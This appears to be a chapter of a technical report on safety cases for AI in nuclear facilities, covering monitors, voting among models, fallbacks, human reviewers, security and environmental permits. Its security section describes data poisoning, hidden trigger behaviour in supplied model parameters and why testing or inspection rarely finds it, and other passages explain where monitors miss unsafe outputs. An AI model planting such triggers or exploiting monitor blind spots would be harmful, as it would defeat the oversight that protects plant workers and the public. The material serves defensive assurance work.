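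For some tasks, only the simpler question matters. Suppose an AI plans where to put 20 heat-producing waste packages in a store with 20 positions. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible arrangements, far too many to try. But a conventional program can add up the heat and radiation at each point for any one arrangement, and reject it if it exceeds a limit. The store would be no less safe if the AI proposed a hundred bad plans before a good one. Adelard gives the similar example of trying out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant.

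Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the answer is a judgement about the world. To check a judgement that a photographed drum is sound, a person or another system must judge the same photograph or inspect the drum. A check by calculation is also only as reliable as the calculation, as the reference governor's errors showed.

Simple monitors have drawbacks too. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. For example, a monitor that can barely tell a shadow from an obstacle has to stop a robot for both. Designers normally don't let the monitor use the AI's outputs, because they may be wrong. The paper derives conditions under which the monitor can use those outputs without losing its safety guarantees.

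### What the monitor does not recognise

Like the glovebox guard, a monitor can work perfectly and still let through an unsafe output that it does not recognise. If *c* is the fraction of unsafe outputs it recognises, its coverage, and *q* is its probability of failure on demand, the fraction that gets through is

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

With 99% coverage and a *q* of 1 in 100, about 2% get through. Better hardware that reduced *q* to 1 in 10,000 would cut this to 1.01%, and a monitor that never broke down would still pass 1%. Beyond a certain point, money would be better spent on coverage than on reliability.

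Coverage is also harder to measure, because it depends on which mistakes the AI makes. If moderator dilution accounted for one in 20 unfamiliar accidents and SCOPE caught all the others, its coverage would be about 95%. If dilution accounted for half, coverage would be 54%. Retraining the AI can change a monitor's coverage even if the monitor stays the same, because the new model will make different mistakes.

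If a monitor caught all 299 unsafe outputs in a representative sample, that would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it catches at least 99% of unsafe outputs. Engineers can create unsafe outputs for the test by feeding in false readings or dangerous commands, but they will tend to include only the mistakes they have thought of. A second monitor helps if it misses different outputs. Two monitors that each recognise 90% of unsafe outputs catch 99% between them if their misses are unrelated, but only 90% if they miss the same ones.

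A monitor can catch every instance of a precisely defined hazard. For example, a limit that keeps the tank's cooling valve at least 20% open will block every command to close it further, but the dutyholder still has to show that this opening always provides enough flow. By contrast, Adelard's route map classes plausible wrong answers as undetectable by conventional monitors, and it lists the amount of risk reduction that monitors can achieve as a subject for research.

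### Two votes out of four

Comparing several models may catch a plausible wrong answer. In the 2023 trial, ONR and the Environment Agency recorded a suggestion to use two-out-of-four voting, which Sizewell B's protection system uses for its four channels. For weld inspection, four models could examine each radiograph, and a radiographer would review it if at least two reported a defect.

The vote misses a defect when three or four of the models miss it. If each model misses 2% of defects, and the misses are independent, the probability is

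4 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. That is over 600 times better than one model.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's misses are defects that all four miss, perhaps cracks at an angle that hardly shows on film. These make up 0.2% of all defects. If the other misses remain independent, the probability becomes

0.002 + 4 × 0.018<sup>3</sup> × 0.982 + 0.018<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.002,

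or about 2 in 1,000. The vote is still ten times better than one model, but it misses over 60 times as many defects as the first calculation predicted. Adding more models would hardly help, because they would probably miss the same cracks.

The number of votes required also affects false alarms. If each model independently raises a false alarm on 5% of sound welds, the results are:

| Models that must report a defect | Misses per million defects, if independent | Misses per million defects, if a tenth are shared | False alarms on sound welds |
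|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 32 | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 2,300 | 3,900 | 0.05% |

When the four voters tend to miss the same defects, requiring only one vote catches almost no more defects than requiring two, but raises 13 times as many false alarms. Requiring two votes out of four is therefore a sensible choice here, mainly because it reduces false alarms.

Models can miss the same defects without sharing a fault, because some defects are harder for all of them to detect. Suppose 90% of defects are clear and 10% are faint, and each model misses 0.5% of the clear ones and 15.5% of the faint ones, which is still 2% overall. Even if the models err independently on each film, the vote misses about 1.3 defects in 1,000, nearly all of them faint.

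### Evidence that errors are shared

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, when some hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities, working separately, each write their own version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In a million random tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

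Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of the 48 programs that passed an initial screening, two or more failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures involved ambiguous or particularly hard parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 tests and groups of three failed an average of 131, while about two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, groups of three would have failed less than one test on average. The experiment therefore supports voting as a way to improve software, but counts strongly against multiplying the programs' failure rates together in a safety case.

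Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% of that improvement when the same model had written them all.

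Separately trained models share errors too. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined the answers of 17 models to questions about images by vote. The vote was right on 86.7% of the questions, compared with 86.3% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 95.1%. Related models sometimes made the same mistake and outvoted a correct model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote of 15 models did worse than the best of them.

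Using separate developers is not enough to prevent this. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined COVID-19 forecasts from different teams that US health authorities had combined. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, combining them would have improved on a simple baseline by about 97%, but the actual improvement was 34%. Better models may make the problem worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

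None of these studies used weld radiographs, so the proportion of shared misses for weld models could be higher or lower than a tenth. A dutyholder can find out only by testing all the models on the same defects and counting how often they fail together, which in effect tests the vote as one system. To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the vote misses no more than 1 defect in 1,000, the dutyholder needs to test it on 2,995 defects without a miss, however many models take part.

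Making the voters more different from each other should help more than adding more of them. Four models trained on the same films, with labels from the same radiographers, can make the same mistakes for many reasons. An ultrasonic inspection may find a crack that hardly shows on any film. ONR and the Environment Agency list conventional systems and digital twins, as well as other AI models, among the sources of diversity.

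### Falling back to a safe state

Detecting a fault does not prevent harm unless something happens in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends deciding in advance, for each condition a monitor watches, which signal it uses, what threshold triggers a response, what the response is, how soon it must happen, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For the 10-tonne waste tank, the plan might be:

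| Trigger | Automatic response | Time to the next threshold with no cooling | Who can return the tank to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid above 60°C | An alarm sounds and the AI stays in control | 70 minutes | The operator |
| Liquid above 65°C | A conventional controller replaces the AI and opens the cooling valve fully | 70 minutes | The shift supervisor, after finding the cause |
| Liquid above 70°C | The backup cooling starts | 80 minutes until it would be too late to start it | The engineers responsible for the safety case |

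The second row is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one near the edge of the safe region. It suits the tank because a conventional controller can keep the liquid cool, even if it wastes water. Adelard expects adequate conventional fallbacks to be unusual. Sites tend to choose AI for jobs that conventional software does badly, so the fallback is more often a person.

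The fallback needs enough radiographers to review the films that the monitor stops the weld models from clearing. Those films can safely wait for review. But if the monitor rejected cases at the same rate as the screen for accident simulations, radiographers would have to review about 63% of films, and the AI would lose most of its benefit.

ONR and the Environment Agency want the system to go into a safe state automatically and give the operator "sufficient time" to make an informed decision. They do not specify how many minutes that is, and the right number depends on the plant. If an operator needs 5 minutes to respond to the 60°C alarm, 30 to find the cause and 20 to open a valve by hand, the total of 55 minutes fits within the 70 minutes available before the conventional controller takes over. In the 1-tonne tank, the same temperature rise takes 7 minutes, so the automatic response has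 to make the tank safe without the operator's help.

Slowing or restricting operation is sometimes a better first response than a full stop. ONR and the Environment Agency mention a "slow mode" as a possible safe state, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes escalating gradually. When a measurement first crosses a limit, the system narrows the range of actions the AI may take. If the problem persists, the system switches to more conservative operation, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action. This reduces disruption from false alarms, but it suits only hazards that develop slowly enough to allow several steps.

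Stopping can itself be dangerous. If everything around the waste tank were switched off, radioactive decay would go on heating the liquid, so the cooling valve should be one that a spring opens when the power or control signal fails. Leaving the tank at full cooling may not be safe either. If solids could form in cold liquid and block a pipe, the fallback also needs a lower temperature limit.

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to stop while holding a mug. Setting the mug down is a possible fallback, but only if there is a suitable surface and a clear way to reach it. Cutting the power to a robot arm holding a container of radioactive material could make it drop the container. The arm therefore needs brakes that grip when the power fails and a gripper that stays closed. A conventional program could later lower the container onto a fixed shelf. Before the AI resumes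 work, somebody has to check that the area is clear, that the load is stable and that the task still makes sense.

The program that lowers the container must not depend on whatever has just failed. If the arm stopped because its camera gave bad images, the program needs another way to find the shelf, such as position sensors in the arm's joints. The dutyholder should test this fallback with a dummy load in the gripper and the camera switched off.

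## People who check and overrule the AI

When conventional equipment cannot take over from a failing AI, a person usually has to. A safety case can credit that person as a safeguard only if they can recognise the AI's errors and prevent harm in time. Naming a reviewer in a procedure does not show that they can. Adelard warns that organisations often add a person to an AI system as a "liability sink", someone who takes responsibility for problems that may be hard to identify.

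### When a reviewer counts as protection

A person with final authority over an automated system may still fail to catch its errors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how US Army operators of Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In both cases people made the decision to fire and could have held fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

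A reviewer needs independent information, enough time, the skill to recognise an error, the authority to act and a safe action to take. An assessor can check each of these:

| The reviewer needs | What the assessor can do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Hide the AI's output and see what the reviewer can still observe or measure | The only other evidence comes from the AI's own sensor |
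| Enough time | Time several people or crews, from the first sign of trouble to the end of the action | The procedure relies on an average time, or on a reviewer with no other duties |
| Skill | Present a mixture of right and wrong outputs without identifying them | Reviewers catch only obvious errors, or reject many good outputs |
| Authority | Ask who can stop the process at night, and what happened to people who stopped it before | The reviewer has to find a manager first |
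| A safe action | Have the reviewer carry out the action in a realistic trial with the AI switched off | Stopping creates a new hazard, or nobody has used the manual controls for years |

If any of these is missing, the others provide little protection. A radiographer with plenty of time and full authority still cannot find a crack that does not show on the film.

If reviewers catch all 29 wrong outputs in a skill test, that supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of wrong outputs, as the same result would for a weld model. But if the test covers only the site's best reviewer, who knows it is a test, the result is weak evidence of how a tired colleague would perform on a night shift. The test should include everyone who will do the job, in normal working conditions.

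### Following one error

Adelard describes the steps from a person's first suspicion of an AI error to its permanent correction. The sludge project can illustrate these steps, because the AI only recommends how far to fill a storage skip and a qualified operator decides. If a film of dirt on the camera lens made the sludge look stiffer than it is, the AI might recommend filling the skip to 90% when 70% would be right. An overfull skip could spill when a crane moves it.

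- **Noticing a problem.** The operator sees the sludge spreading unusually fast and suspects that something is wrong. Adelard wants operators to raise such concerns even when an investigation may find no fault. They also need to know whom to tell.
- **Detecting the error.** The operator measures the strength of a sample and finds that the AI's estimate is wrong, but does not yet know why.
- **Explaining it.** Engineers compare recent video with older video and find the dirty lens. They can do this only if the system has kept its inputs and outputs.
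- **Controlling it.** The operator stops filling, and the site stops using the AI's recommendations. Staff check every skip they have filled since the last good measurement.
- **Correcting it.** The site cleans the lens and adds a daily lens check. Adelard regards an error as corrected only when a change to the system prevents it from happening again.

Adelard lists explanation before control, but the operator should stop filling as soon as there is serious doubt. Finding the cause could take days.

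A plausible wrong answer goes unnoticed at the first step. If the AI had recommended 78% and the sludge had looked normal, the operator would have had no reason to take a sample, and none of the later steps would have followed. A missing warning can be equally misleading. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes reviewers who fail to act because the system did not prompt them, and who treat the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong.

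The site can catch some of these errors by taking routine measurements, even when nobody suspects a problem. Measuring the sludge in every tenth skip would reveal a lasting fault within ten skips, if the error was large enough to measure. But an error that affected only one skip would have a nine in ten chance of being missed. If a single overfull skip could cause serious harm, the operator would have to measure every skip and should then reconsider whether the AI is useful.

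### How often people catch errors

Researchers measure two opposite mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when it is wrong. Under-reliance is how often the person refuses to switch when it is right. A test has to measure both, because a person could avoid under-reliance by always accepting the AI's answer, or over-reliance by always rejecting it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also recommends measuring both when testing people who work with AI.

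In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. In 20.8% of all trials they overrode correct advice, and in 9.7% they overrode wrong advice. Even if they had always replaced wrong advice with the right answer, their final accuracy would have been

75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%,

which is worse than accepting everything. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

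Richer interfaces did not help participants tell correct advice from wrong advice. Between two of the interfaces, participants became more willing to accept any advice. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

A needless override and a missed error may have very different consequences in a nuclear plant. If overriding the AI means pausing a robot safely, a needless override only wastes time. But reviewers who performed like these participants would let about 61% of the AI's errors through.

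In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Nuclear operators may be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, than the participants in experiments that found it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little stake in the task or knowledge of it. Studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

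However, Stein concludes from evidence in aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry that experts who use accurate automated systems check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails. The two findings are compatible if experts start with less bias but gradually lose the habit of checking. A single test before the AI enters service could miss this change, so the dutyholder should repeat it after staff have worked with the AI for some time.

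### Approval, veto and later sampling

The value of a reviewer also depends on what happens if they do nothing:

| Form of oversight | If the reviewer does nothing | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The action waits | People may approve out of habit | Decisions that can safely wait, such as filling a skip |
| Supervising with a veto | The action goes ahead | The reviewer has to stay alert and act in time | Slow processes with clear signs of trouble and a safe way to stop |
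| Sampling later | The action has already happened | It cannot prevent the first error | Decisions that the site can reverse, or that another barrier backs up |

Adelard considers it most realistic for nuclear uses to have people approve all decisions or the key ones. For more critical uses, or when a site first introduces an AI system, Adelard suggests that the AI act only on request and only on specified tasks. With highly autonomous systems, people may be able to do little more than review logs and trends afterwards.

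Requiring an operator to approve each action gives the strongest protection in theory, but the workload can weaken it. An operator who has to approve 200 actions in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks or other duties. It may be safer to have the operator approve only the 20 actions with the most serious consequences and to put conventional limits on the rest.

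### Attention, handover and skill

A reliable AI can be harder to supervise than a poor one. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, an operator asked to approve 200 actions a shift will encounter a mistake only about once every five shifts. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, and will then no longer be an effective backup.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) suggests keeping operators active by having a language model give them good and bad advice at random, which he calls a "wild idea". In a working control room, deliberately bad advice could cause an accident. The idea would be safer in a simulator, or with old radiographs whose defects are already known.

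Taking over from the AI is itself a hazard. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that safe transfer of control between AI and people is the key criterion for high levels of automation in nuclear plants. In their hazard analysis, they identify many ways this transfer can fail. For example, the AI may ask for help too late, or a person may take control without understanding the state of the plant. There can also be very little time to respond. At the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete transfer from automatic to manual control of the control rods led to excessive reactor power, which rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

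The dutyholder has to measure handover time for each task, including the time people need to work out what is happening. It should plan for the slower crews. A 70-minute allowance is too short if one crew in ten needs 75 minutes, even if the average is 50. The three regulators also want dutyholders to consider when and how to return control to the AI, because a rushed return could start the problem again.

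An unfamiliar AI failure may also leave operators without a suitable procedure. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen and colleagues, 2018) examined five crews of licensed operators in a simulator and found evidence of biased decisions when procedures were insufficient. The sample was small and the data came from a different study, but the participants were active professionals in a realistic setting.

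People may lose skills more slowly than attention, but skills are harder to restore. ONR and the Environment Agency say a hazard analysis should cover unintended consequences, including loss of the skill base. ONR is most concerned about this loss where people make the final decision, or where they have to step in when the AI is unavailable. Bye asks whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene. These are expert concerns, and none of the three sources includes measurements of how quickly skills decline.

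Radiographers who inspect welds could lose their skill in this way. In the earlier example, the AI sent 288 of 10,000 films to a radiographer, and 90 of them showed actionable defects. A radiographer who read only those 288 films would get 97% less practice. They would also see far fewer ordinary welds, since nearly a third of the films would show an actionable defect, compared with one in 100 before. Reading some films from start to finish without the AI would help maintain the skill and let the site check whether it was declining.

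### Distrusting the AI and justifying an override

Participants in the 2023 trial wanted users to start with a "spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI's output where appropriate. They recognised that this was difficult because people tend to trust technology. They also expected that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling the AI.

Distrusting the AI makes sense while nobody knows how often it is wrong. But if the AI becomes more accurate than its users, careless overrides will add errors, as they did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Asking users to give reasons for their overrides could discourage careless ones and produce a useful record of disagreements.

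The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that fewer operators will correct the AI's mistakes if they have to write a page to overrule it but can accept its advice with one click. They may also fear blame if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong.

One solution is to require more justification when an override is less cautious than the AI's advice. In the trial's structural inspection example, an engineer who wants to inspect a part that the AI has ruled out should be free to do so, unless the inspection carries a significant radiation dose. An engineer who wants to skip an inspection that the AI recommends should have to explain why. An operator should be able to stop a robot first and give reasons later. For the most serious decisions, the site could also require reasons for accepting the AI's advice.

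### What design, training and analysis can do

**Interface design** can make errors easier to investigate. Adelard recommends labelling AI-generated information, keeping logs that users can search, and letting users correct an output or return to a trusted state. Bye thinks that explaining the grounds for an AI's conclusion is more achievable than explaining its inner workings. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were right.

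The order in which reviewers see information may matter more than the amount. Stein is concerned about reviewers who routinely see the AI's output before forming their own judgement. An interface could hide the output until the reviewer has recorded an answer. This preserves an independent check but saves little labour, so a site might use it only for high-consequence decisions and a random sample of the others.

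An NRC review found that adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as conditions change, helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, although the research was limited. To support a claim about a particular control room, a dutyholder would need tests like those in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), which used full-scope nuclear simulators and licensed crews to study displays that show what the automation is doing.

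**Training** should cover how the AI fails, how to take over from it and how to restore it to service. Adelard also expects operators to understand data and, in effect, to be able to do the task without the AI. A short introduction to AI may not be enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about national security scenarios. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey compared different people, so it does not show that training causes over-reliance, but it is a reason to test operators after a course.

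Realistic tests of human reviewers need subtle errors. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians each received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones from a simulated AI. The researchers put the wrong ones in borderline cases, where a real system might fail, and limited their number so that participants would not stop trusting the AI. A nuclear site could test its reviewers the same way.

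**Human reliability analysis** estimates how likely people are to fail at a defined task, given factors such as time, stress, training and the quality of displays. Adelard points out that it relies on accurate descriptions of the system and clear criteria for success, which AI often lacks. Bye, however, thinks most modern methods remain usable because they start from the person's role, whatever technology that person is using.

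Bye's argument is convincing for a task such as opening a valve within 20 minutes of an alarm, because the task is the same whether an AI or a conventional controller has failed. It is less convincing for recognising a plausible wrong answer, because the difficulty depends on which errors the AI makes and how believable they are, and retraining could change both.

The analysis also has to allow for the AI's influence on the reviewer. Suppose the AI and a person working alone are each wrong in one case in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case in 100. But if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and accepts 61% of its errors, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the reviewer will accept a wrong answer in about six cases in 100. Licensed operators might catch far more errors, but the dutyholder needs test results from its own reviewers before it can claim this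 in the safety case.

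## Security and environmental evidence

Tests, monitors and reviewers are mostly there to catch accidental errors, and their failure rates do not account for an attacker who chooses when the AI fails. A safety, security and environmental case therefore needs evidence that an attacker cannot easily make the AI fail, and that the system limits the harm if one does. The case must also cover environmental harm that may go unnoticed at first, such as a radioactive item going to the wrong disposal site without setting off an alarm.

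### What an opaque model adds to security

Attackers can target any computer on a nuclear site, but a learned model gives them additional opportunities. ONR describes AI systems as "uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks". Somebody could compromise the corrosion model in four ways:

- **Corrupted training data**, also known as data poisoning. Somebody adds or relabels photographs so that the model learns a wrong rule, although the training program itself works correctly.
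- **Hidden behaviour in supplied parameters.** The model scores ordinary photographs well but gives a wrong answer when a particular feature, called a trigger, is present. A dutyholder could acquire this behaviour with a base model that another company trained.
- **Misleading inputs.** The model is sound, but somebody changes what the camera sees or the signal it sends.
- **Compromised updates.** A sound model passes every test, and a later delivery replaces it with a different one.

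Conventional software can contain hidden instructions too, but a reviewer with the source code can look for them. At Sizewell B, analysts could also compare the contents of the chips with the source code. A file of parameters has no readable source to compare it with. Retraining on the same photographs may produce a different file, so a mismatch would not show that anyone had tampered with the original.

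Statistical testing does little to show whether a model has a hidden trigger that makes it fail. Suppose such a trigger appears by chance in one photograph in a million. If the model passes 2,995 tests without a failure, that supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in ordinary operation, but there is only a 0.3% chance that any of the test photographs contained the trigger. The test result no longer applies once somebody can put the trigger in front of the camera, because the model may then fail every time.

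Recent research on model internals gives little reason to expect that inspection would find the trigger. Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a sentence can change most of the features an inspector would see, so a search by feature labels could easily mislead. Formal verification covers only specified changes, and a trigger may be one that nobody thought of. Explanation methods such as SHAP analyse one output at a time, so the inspector would first need a photograph containing the trigger.

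Those researchers were not looking for planted behaviour, and someone who plants it has a reason to hide it. An inspection that finds no planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The security case has to rely more on controlling who can alter the model and on limiting what a compromised model can do.

### Defences a case can rest on

ONR wants dutyholders to treat AI supply chain security as a continuous obligation, not a single check before purchase. It considers rigorous provenance critical for all third-party data, models and software, and says that demonstrating security depends on strict supplier checks.

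**Provenance records** trace a model back to its data. If a site learns that somebody tampered with one contractor's labels, the records show which photographs that contractor handled and which models were trained on them. Without these records, the site may have to stop using every model it cannot show to be unaffected. According to ExecutiveGov's *Data Integrity Key to AI Systems in Nuclear Industry, Regulatory Agencies Say*, the Canadian, UK and US regulators want developers to curate, validate and govern data throughout its life.

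The dutyholder also needs to check a sample of the labels, because records do not show that the labels are right. Suppose somebody has changed 50 of 10,000 labels. If a second person relabels 500 photographs chosen at random, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one changed label. If only five labels have been changed, there is a 77% chance that the sample includes none of them. Even when the second person finds a wrong label, it may look like an ordinary mistake.

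**Signed versions** protect a model after its release. The supplier calculates a short code from the parameter file and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one parameter, the code no longer matches and the site can refuse to load the file. The site can also record the code of the version it tested and set the equipment to run only that version. However, a supplier can unknowingly sign a corrupted model, so a valid signature shows where the file came from but not that it is safe.

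Network separation reduces the number of ways to reach the model. A static model that scores photographs on site does not need an internet connection. Updates still have to be delivered, perhaps on a contractor's memory stick, so the case has to cover that route as well.

Supplier checks need to cover more than the company that signs the contract. In *Regulating AI for Nuclear Security*, the ONR inspector Warren Cain (2024) lists hostile states and counterfeit equipment among the concerns about high-risk vendors. He also mentions mapping the supply chain. For an AI product, the map should include the firms that collected and labelled the data and the developer of any base model.

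**Barriers that do not depend on the model** limit the harm when other defences fail. A strong glovebox wall withstands an impact from the robot arm whether a fault or an attacker caused it. ONR and the Environment Agency's advice to assume that the AI will fail therefore also covers a compromised model, as long as analysts consider the most harmful commands it could send.

An active guard, unlike a steel wall, has software that an attacker can infect, so it needs its own protection. Safety calculations usually assume that the AI and the guard fail independently, but an attacker who can reach both can make them fail together. Multiplying their failure rates would then greatly understate the risk. For example, if engineers update both from the same laptop, one infected laptop could defeat both.

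A guard that uses a different kind of sensor is also harder to mislead. Paint that changes how an item looks to one camera would also affect a second camera, but it barely changes the gamma radiation the item gives off.

### Where safety and security conflict

Some changes that make a site safer also make it harder to secure. Cain's example is remote monitoring, which reduces safety risk but increases reliance on security. Suppose a waste store sends temperature readings and pictures to an AI system in a distant control centre. Workers then enter the store less often and receive a lower dose. But an attacker might use the link to falsify the readings or, if it carries data both ways, to send commands to the store's equipment.

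A one-way link would keep commands out, but it would also prevent staff at the control centre from starting a fan or stopping a crane in an emergency. The dutyholder could leave those actions to conventional equipment and people at the store. If staff must be able to act remotely, the safety case may require a second link in case the first fails, and the dutyholder then has to defend both against attack.

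Software corrections cause a similar conflict. Cain lists conflicts between the pace of security and licensing constraints, and between exposure to vulnerabilities and patching. When someone finds a weakness in a program, security staff may want to correct it within days, before attackers can use it, but safety staff will want to test the corrected system first. If the test needs 299 drums and inspectors can open ten a day, it will take 30 working days. During that time the site could disconnect the system or rely on a barrier that makes the AI's errors harmless. It should decide which before the first urgent correction arrives.

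Responding to an attack can also create a hazard. Security staff may want to isolate a compromised controller at once, but if it runs the cooling for a tank of radioactive liquid, the backup has to be ready first. Attackers can exploit automatic shutdowns too. If a monitor stops the plant whenever its camera sends unfamiliar images, anyone who can disturb the camera can stop the plant. The shutdown state therefore has to remain safe even if somebody triggers it repeatedly.

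Safety and security staff may see the same problem differently. Cain lists different cultures and mindsets among the difficulties of connecting industrial equipment with office networks. A dutyholder can reduce this risk by having safety and security staff review each proposed link, update and shutdown together.

International advice on these choices is still limited. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that their existing paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. Churchill (2024), in *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, listed security and remote operation among the possible topics for a further paper by the three regulators.

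### How environmental permits apply to AI

In England, the operator of a nuclear site needs an environmental permit to dispose of radioactive waste. The Environment Agency's *RSR permits for nuclear licensed sites* (2020) explains the conditions of these radioactive substances regulation (RSR) permits. None of the conditions mentions AI, but several would apply to AI that sorts or measures waste.

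One condition requires the operator to use the best available techniques (BAT) to characterise, sort and segregate solid waste, so that each type can go by the best overall disposal route. "Techniques" include the technology and how people design, build, maintain, operate and dismantle the installation. The BAT argument for an AI sorter must therefore cover the lamps, camera cleaning, operator training and control of contractors, as well as the model. Participants in the 2023 trial also asked whether suitable disposal routes existed for the AI system itself, since a contaminated robot or camera becomes radioactive waste.

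BAT changes as technology improves. ONR's definition takes account of comparable methods operators have recently tried successfully, advances in knowledge, cost, installation time, and the nature and volume of the discharges. AI may qualify as an advance, but nuclear plants have few operating examples for comparison, so the first dutyholders to use it will depend heavily on their own trials. For the 2025–26 sandbox, ONR planned workshops to compare AI with non-AI solutions under BAT and ALARP.

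An operator that can achieve lower disposals by using BAT must do so, even if it is already within its permit's disposal limits. Once one site has shown that an AI sorter works well, other sites with similar waste may find it harder to justify slower or less accurate methods.

Further conditions apply if the operator uses the AI to measure waste or to show that it is complying with the permit. The operator must set criteria for accepting such systems into service before it selects or installs the equipment. The agency's guidance includes software, so the operator must decide what accuracy is good enough before it chooses a model. It must also tell the agency in advance about any change to its methods of determining radioactivity that could alter the results. Retraining a model that estimates activity would probably count as such a change.

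Another condition normally requires 28 days' notice of management changes that could significantly affect compliance. ONR and the Environment Agency note that self-learning systems may pose challenges for the guidance on this condition and on written operating arrangements. An operator can give notice before installing a new static model, but cannot easily describe in advance what a self-learning model will learn. According to ONR, a 2024 review for the Environment Agency found no significant issues with the permit conditions for digital and robotic innovation, including AI, although some of the regulatory principles might need minor changes for clarity.

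An operator that disposes of waste by a route its permit does not allow must notify the Environment Agency without delay, and may have to take the waste back. The agency's *Radioactive substances activities assessing environmental permit compliance* adds that officers record every breach they identify, and that the law normally requires them to put the assessment report on a public register. A sorting error can therefore be serious for the operator even if it exposes nobody to radiation.

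### The sludge trial

The sludge project, one of the two waste applications in the 2025–26 trial, would use AI to advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The model only finds the outline of each falling drop in a video. Established algorithms then use changes in the outline to estimate the sludge's strength. This division helps the safety case because a reviewer can compare the model's outline with the edge of the drop, but cannot see the sludge's strength in a video. Engineers can test the algorithms separately by giving them hand-drawn outlines.

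ONR does not say how the system would combine the results for each set of three drops, but the aim of getting at least two right would work well if the system used the middle result. Whenever two of the three are within the permitted range, the middle one must be too. Suppose the true strength is 100 pascals and a result within 10% counts as correct. If the results are 96, 104 and 300, the middle one, 104, is correct. The average would be 167, which would make the sludge look much stiffer than it is and could lead the operator to overfill the skip.

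Using the middle result does not correct the error if a dirty lens distorts all three drops in the same way. The three drops may also differ from the rest of the skip if the sludge has settled into layers. The operator, who makes the final decision, would need an occasional physical measurement to detect either problem.

Underfilling also causes problems. To store 1,000 cubic metres of sludge in 2-cubic-metre skips, a site would need 556 skips if it filled them to 90%, and 715 if it filled them to 70%. The extra skips take up storage space, and workers or machines have to handle each one. If the operator always chose a low fill level because nobody trusted the AI, the skips would be less likely to spill, but the site might struggle to show that it was using BAT. ONR reports that Sellafield Ltd has published a potential saving of £100 million to £500 million for this application.

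### What catches an item the AI never flags

The other waste application separates intermediate-level waste from low-level or non-radioactive waste. Intermediate-level waste is more radioactive, and sites must store it until a suitable disposal facility is available. The AI finds about 80% of its targets, and a gamma detector checks only the items the AI picks out. The developers want to work faster while keeping the manual process's record of no misconsigned waste (waste sent by the wrong route).

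Careful human inspection and gamma checks together produced that record. Improving the detector alone would not maintain it, because the items the AI misses never reach the detector.

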